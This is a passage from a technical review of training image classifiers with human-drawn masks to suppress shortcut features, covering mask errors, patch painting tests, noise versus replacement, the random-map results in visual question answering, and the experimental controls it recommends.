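Ghitu and colleagues tested four kinds of error on their two synthetic datasets. They moved masks far from the patch, shifted them slightly so they still overlapped it, shrank them, and enlarged them. Enlarging the masks reduced accuracy the most, which fits the linear example, since an enlarged mask suppresses part of the digit or lesion. Moving and shifting them also reduced accuracy, especially on Decoy-DERM, where the masks are large. Shrinking them had little effect.

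Based on the linear example, shrunken masks should have done much worse than they did. One possible reason is that a network needs large weights to get the same signal from a few uncovered pixels, while weight decay and ordinary gradient training both tend to favour small weights spread over many pixels. It would be risky to count on this when the uncovered part is a separate object rather than the edge of a patch.

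Ghitu and colleagues advise practitioners to prioritize the quality of masks over their quantity. This advice is reasonable for R4 on these datasets, and it suggests drawing an irrelevance mask slightly too small rather than too large. The advice is less clearly right for the gradient penalty and IBP-Ex, which also performed worse when masks were scarce and weight decay was low.

### Painting out the patch

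A network can still depend on the region a mask marks, even when the mask is accurate. Heo and colleagues checked this on ISIC by painting over the patches in benign test images with a mean colour that resembles skin.

| Training method | Accuracy with patch | Accuracy with patch painted over |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-Ex | 99.0 ± 0.3 | 62.2 ± 17.0 |
| IBP-Ex | 98.5 ± 1.0 | 81.6 ± 16.5 |
| IBP-Ex and gradient penalty | 99.6 ± 0.2 | 82.5 ± 9.5 |

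The paint covers only pixels that the masks mark as irrelevant, so a network that ignored those pixels would give the same answers with or without the paint. On average, the PGD-Ex networks changed their answer on at least 37 per cent of the images, and the IBP-Ex networks on at least 17 per cent. This difference did not show in worst-group accuracy, where the two methods scored 64.4 and 64.2.

Heo and colleagues attribute the advantage of IBP-Ex to its bound, which includes plain skin if the budget is large enough, while PGD-Ex trains on a single perturbation. The explanation is plausible, but the 19.4-point difference may be due to chance, since its standard error is about 14 with three runs per method.

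The test also lacks results for ERM and Avg-Ex, so it doesn't show how much the masks helped. When Nauta and colleagues painted artificial skin over the patches, their ordinary VGG16 still classified 78.8 per cent of benign images correctly, close to the figure for IBP-Ex. The networks and the painting differ too much between the two tests to rank the methods, but an ERM network tested on the same painted images might have done better than one would expect from the table.

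A model can still use any shortcut that nobody has masked. Ghitu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that relied less on one shortcut came to rely more on others. They argue that this is a failure to identify and mask shortcuts, not a failure of the training method. They may be right, but whoever deploys the model still has to deal with any remaining shortcut, such as the smaller scale of the lesions in ISIC's patched images.

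### Noise does not make an object disappear

Random pixel noise is a poor imitation of a missing patch because most of the information in the patch survives it. Suppose that a patch of n pixels differs from skin by Δ in average brightness, and that both are covered in noise. A detector that averages the pixels and compares the result with a threshold halfway between the two makes an error with probability

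$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt n}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With Δ = 0.3, n = 400 and σ = 2, the strongest noise that Heo and colleagues tried, the detector is wrong only 6.7 per cent of the time. With σ = 0.3 it is practically never wrong. A convolutional network can easily compute such an average, so it can keep a low loss under noise while relying heavily on the patch.

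Replacing the region removes its contents instead of obscuring them. With replacement content r, the perturbed image becomes

$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot r .$$

A training program can use x′ in place of the noisy image in Avg-Ex for about the same computation. The choice of r matters:

- **A mean colour** erases everything inside the region but leaves a flat block with a visible outline. If only one class has masks, the block itself reveals the class.
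- **Shuffled pixels** keep the image's overall range of brightness and colour but destroy shapes. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, fill the masked region with pixels from a scrambled copy of the same image, and scramble it afresh each time the network sees it. An unusual colour could survive this as scattered dots.
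- **Content from another image** can look natural, so the network has no easy way to tell an altered image from an original. But the program needs accurate outlines, and it must choose the content independently of the label.

Even natural-looking replacements don't remove the shortcut if training also includes the clean images. Suppose two classes are equally common and a region of the original images always matches the label. With α = 1, half of the training loss comes from clean images, where the region always matches, and half from altered ones, where it matches half the time. The region therefore still matches the label in 75 per cent of cases. Dropping the clean loss would remove the link completely. Tao and Shokri make the related argument that removing a known shortcut from the data is simpler and more effective than penalising the model for using it.

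The choice between noise and replacement also affects test results. When Heo and colleagues filled the backgrounds of their leaf photographs with a mean colour, PGD-Ex with the gradient penalty scored 8.5 points higher than the penalty alone. With noise instead, the advantage ranged from 1.1 points at the weakest setting to 16 at the strongest. The test is meant to represent a leaf's surroundings outside the laboratory, but neither kind of background resembles them.

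### When the context is evidence

A map can also exclude something useful, like the flame in Singla and colleagues' matchstick photograph. They point out that a bright flame can hide the match even when the match is in view.

Their finding that spurious features usually do harm comes from the neurons of the attack-trained ResNet-50 used to make their masks, without any added noise. For each of 324 classes with at least one core feature and one spurious feature, they compared photographs the network had correctly assigned to the class with photographs of other things it had wrongly assigned to it.

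In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned photographs activated the spurious neurons more strongly and the core neurons less strongly than the correctly assigned ones. For example, the network classified a fireboat as an airship, apparently because of a cloudy sky. In 17 classes, the pattern was reversed. In the other 223, both kinds of neuron responded more strongly to the same group of photographs, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Because spurious features helped in some classes, Singla and colleagues warn that removing them all may have unintended consequences.

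The flame is spurious by Singla and Feizi's definition, because it is not part of the object, but it is not spurious by the statistical definition. When the match is hidden, the flame makes a matchstick more likely, so in deployment it adds information beyond what the core region provides. Whether noise should cover the flame depends on where people will use the classifier, because the flame helps in ordinary photographs but could mislead among pictures of candles and gas stoves.

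CoRM adds no noise when the core region is unknown. This rule would preserve the flame, but only if someone records that the match is missing from that photograph.

### Random maps in visual question answering

The most serious doubt about human maps comes from visual question answering (VQA), where a model receives a picture and a question about it. Such models often answer from the wording alone. If most training questions about the colour of bananas have the answer "yellow", a model can give that answer without using the picture. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes this shortcut by giving each type of question a different mix of answers in training and testing.

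Two methods, HINT and SCR, had used human annotations to raise accuracy on this dataset by 8 to 10 points. HINT penalises a model for ranking the importance of image regions differently from people. SCR penalises it if unimportant regions affect the correct answer more than important ones do, or if the most influential region supports a wrong answer more strongly than the correct one.

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) retrained both methods with maps that should have been useless. They inverted the human scores so that irrelevant regions counted as important, assigned fixed random scores, or drew new random scores every epoch. The table gives mean accuracy over five runs. VQAv2 is a companion dataset with the same mix of answers in training and testing.

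| Maps | HINT, VQA-CPv2 | SCR, VQA-CPv2 | HINT, VQAv2 | SCR, VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Inverted | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

On VQA-CPv2, models trained on the useless maps scored within 0.2 points of those trained on human maps, and statistical tests found no significant differences among them (p ≥ 0.3). The models also tended to get the same questions right and wrong. HINT trained on human maps agreed in this way with its three variants on 90 to 92 per cent of questions, and with the model trained without maps on 84 per cent.

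Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation, meaning that the extra loss term makes the model fit the training data less closely. Accuracy on the VQA-CPv2 training set fell from 84.0 per cent to between 69.6 and 75.9 per cent. The usual training answers are wrong more often in the test set, so a model that learns them less well does better there. On VQAv2, where those answers remain useful, the same training reduced accuracy.

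They tested this explanation with a penalty that uses no maps. It pushes the score of every possible answer, correct or not, towards zero. With the penalty applied to 1 per cent of the training data, the model reached 48.9 per cent accuracy on VQA-CPv2, about the same as with the methods that use human maps, and it lost less accuracy on VQAv2.

### What the result does to masked training

The human maps did have some effect in these experiments. Shrestha and colleagues measured how often the region that most influenced a correct answer was not among the three most relevant ones. The rates were lowest with human maps, but they were still 70 per cent for HINT and 80 per cent for SCR. HINT also lost one to two points less on VQAv2 with human maps than with the others. The small shift in the models' attention did not improve their scores on the main test.

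Reich and Schultz (2024) argue in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* that the usual experiments are unfair to these methods. Large VQA systems often receive a list of features describing image regions instead of the picture itself, and those features may omit what the question is about. If the features for a region containing a mug describe only the table, directing the model to that region can't help it answer a question about the mug. They report that the methods are much more effective once training and testing no longer rely on the assumption that the relevant information is present. This could explain why human maps had so little effect, but it does not show that the earlier gains came from the content of the maps.

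Another reason not to apply the result directly to masked noise is that the shortcut in VQA-CPv2 is in the question, while the maps cover only the picture, so even a perfect map could not mark it. In ISIC, the mask covers the shortcut itself. In the linear example, correct masks reduced the decoys' share to 0.67 and random masks only to 0.93, so the location of the noise should matter when the mask covers the shortcut.

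In experiments by Ghitu and colleagues (2025), misplaced masks lowered accuracy. The networks of Chen and colleagues (2026) did better on unfamiliar data sources with human maps than with greyscale copies of the photographs. These results suggest that a map's content can matter, but they don't measure how much of Avg-Ex's gain depends on it. Noise can also improve a network without any map, as Rifai and colleagues found on handwritten digits.

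### Better saliency without better generalisation

Viviano and colleagues examined a related assumption, that a network whose saliency matches an expert's mask will also do better on new data. They trained ResNet-18 networks with two kinds of gradient penalty and with two methods that compare the network's internal features for an image and a masked copy. The simpler of these, ActDiff, minimises

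$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\big\|o(x_{\text{masked}})-o(x)\big\|_2 ,$$

where o is the output of a late layer and the masked copy has shuffled pixels outside the expert's region. As a control, they also trained a network on the masked copies alone, with no term for saliency or features.

The synthetic task was to tell images with one cross from images with two. A small box in one of the bottom corners revealed the class in 500 training images, and the test images reversed the rule. A network that relied on the box would therefore have an AUC of 0, as the ordinary network did. ActDiff learned to count the crosses. The gradient penalties kept the network from relying on the box, but training was unstable and never reached the best performance.

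The control also generalised, although its saliency maps still highlighted the box. Its training data contained no intact boxes, so it could not have learned the rule. Someone who judged this network by its saliency maps would have wrongly rejected it.

For the other methods, agreement with the masks and accuracy rose together on the synthetic images. This relationship did not hold on real medical images, where Viviano and colleagues made disease correlate with the hospital that took the image or with the angle of view, and changed the correlation between training and testing. Training with masks improved generalisation, but the networks whose saliency best matched the experts' masks did not consistently generalise best.

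They suggest that poor generalisation may not always be caused by a particular part of the image. A hospital's scanner, for example, can affect contrast throughout an image, like the colour cast described earlier. The finding is stronger evidence against using saliency to measure success than against using masks in training. It is also a reason to prefer tests of behaviour, such as painting out the patch, to pictures of what a network appears to use.

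### Controls for a convincing study

A study of human maps needs a comparison with uninformative maps that cover the same area and have equally soft edges. Giving each image another image's map works well if the shortcut's position varies. If the shortcut is always in the same corner, exchanged maps still cover it, so the study should move the maps to random positions instead. For Avg-Ex, noise of the same strength over the whole image is a further control. Each version needs its own tuning, since a σ that suits human maps may not suit random ones. Weight decay should stay fixed while the number of maps changes, and a second series should vary weight decay without any maps.

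Shrestha and colleagues recommend reporting training accuracy as well as test accuracy, because they would not expect a model that really uses the picture to do drastically worse on its training data. However, a drop alone does not prove failure, because a network that gives up a shortcut may have to lose some training accuracy if the shortcut predicts the training labels better than the object does. The drop is more informative when random maps cause an equally large one. Shrestha and colleagues also call for synthetic datasets in which the relevant region of every image is known.

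The final test should replace the masked region with realistic content in images of every class, and include ERM and Avg-Ex. Painting over an equally large area elsewhere would show whether the network is reacting to the paint. Three runs are too few if results vary as much as they did for PGD-Ex in the patch-removal test. With a standard deviation of 17 points, each method needs about 23 runs for a ten-point difference to be twice its standard error.
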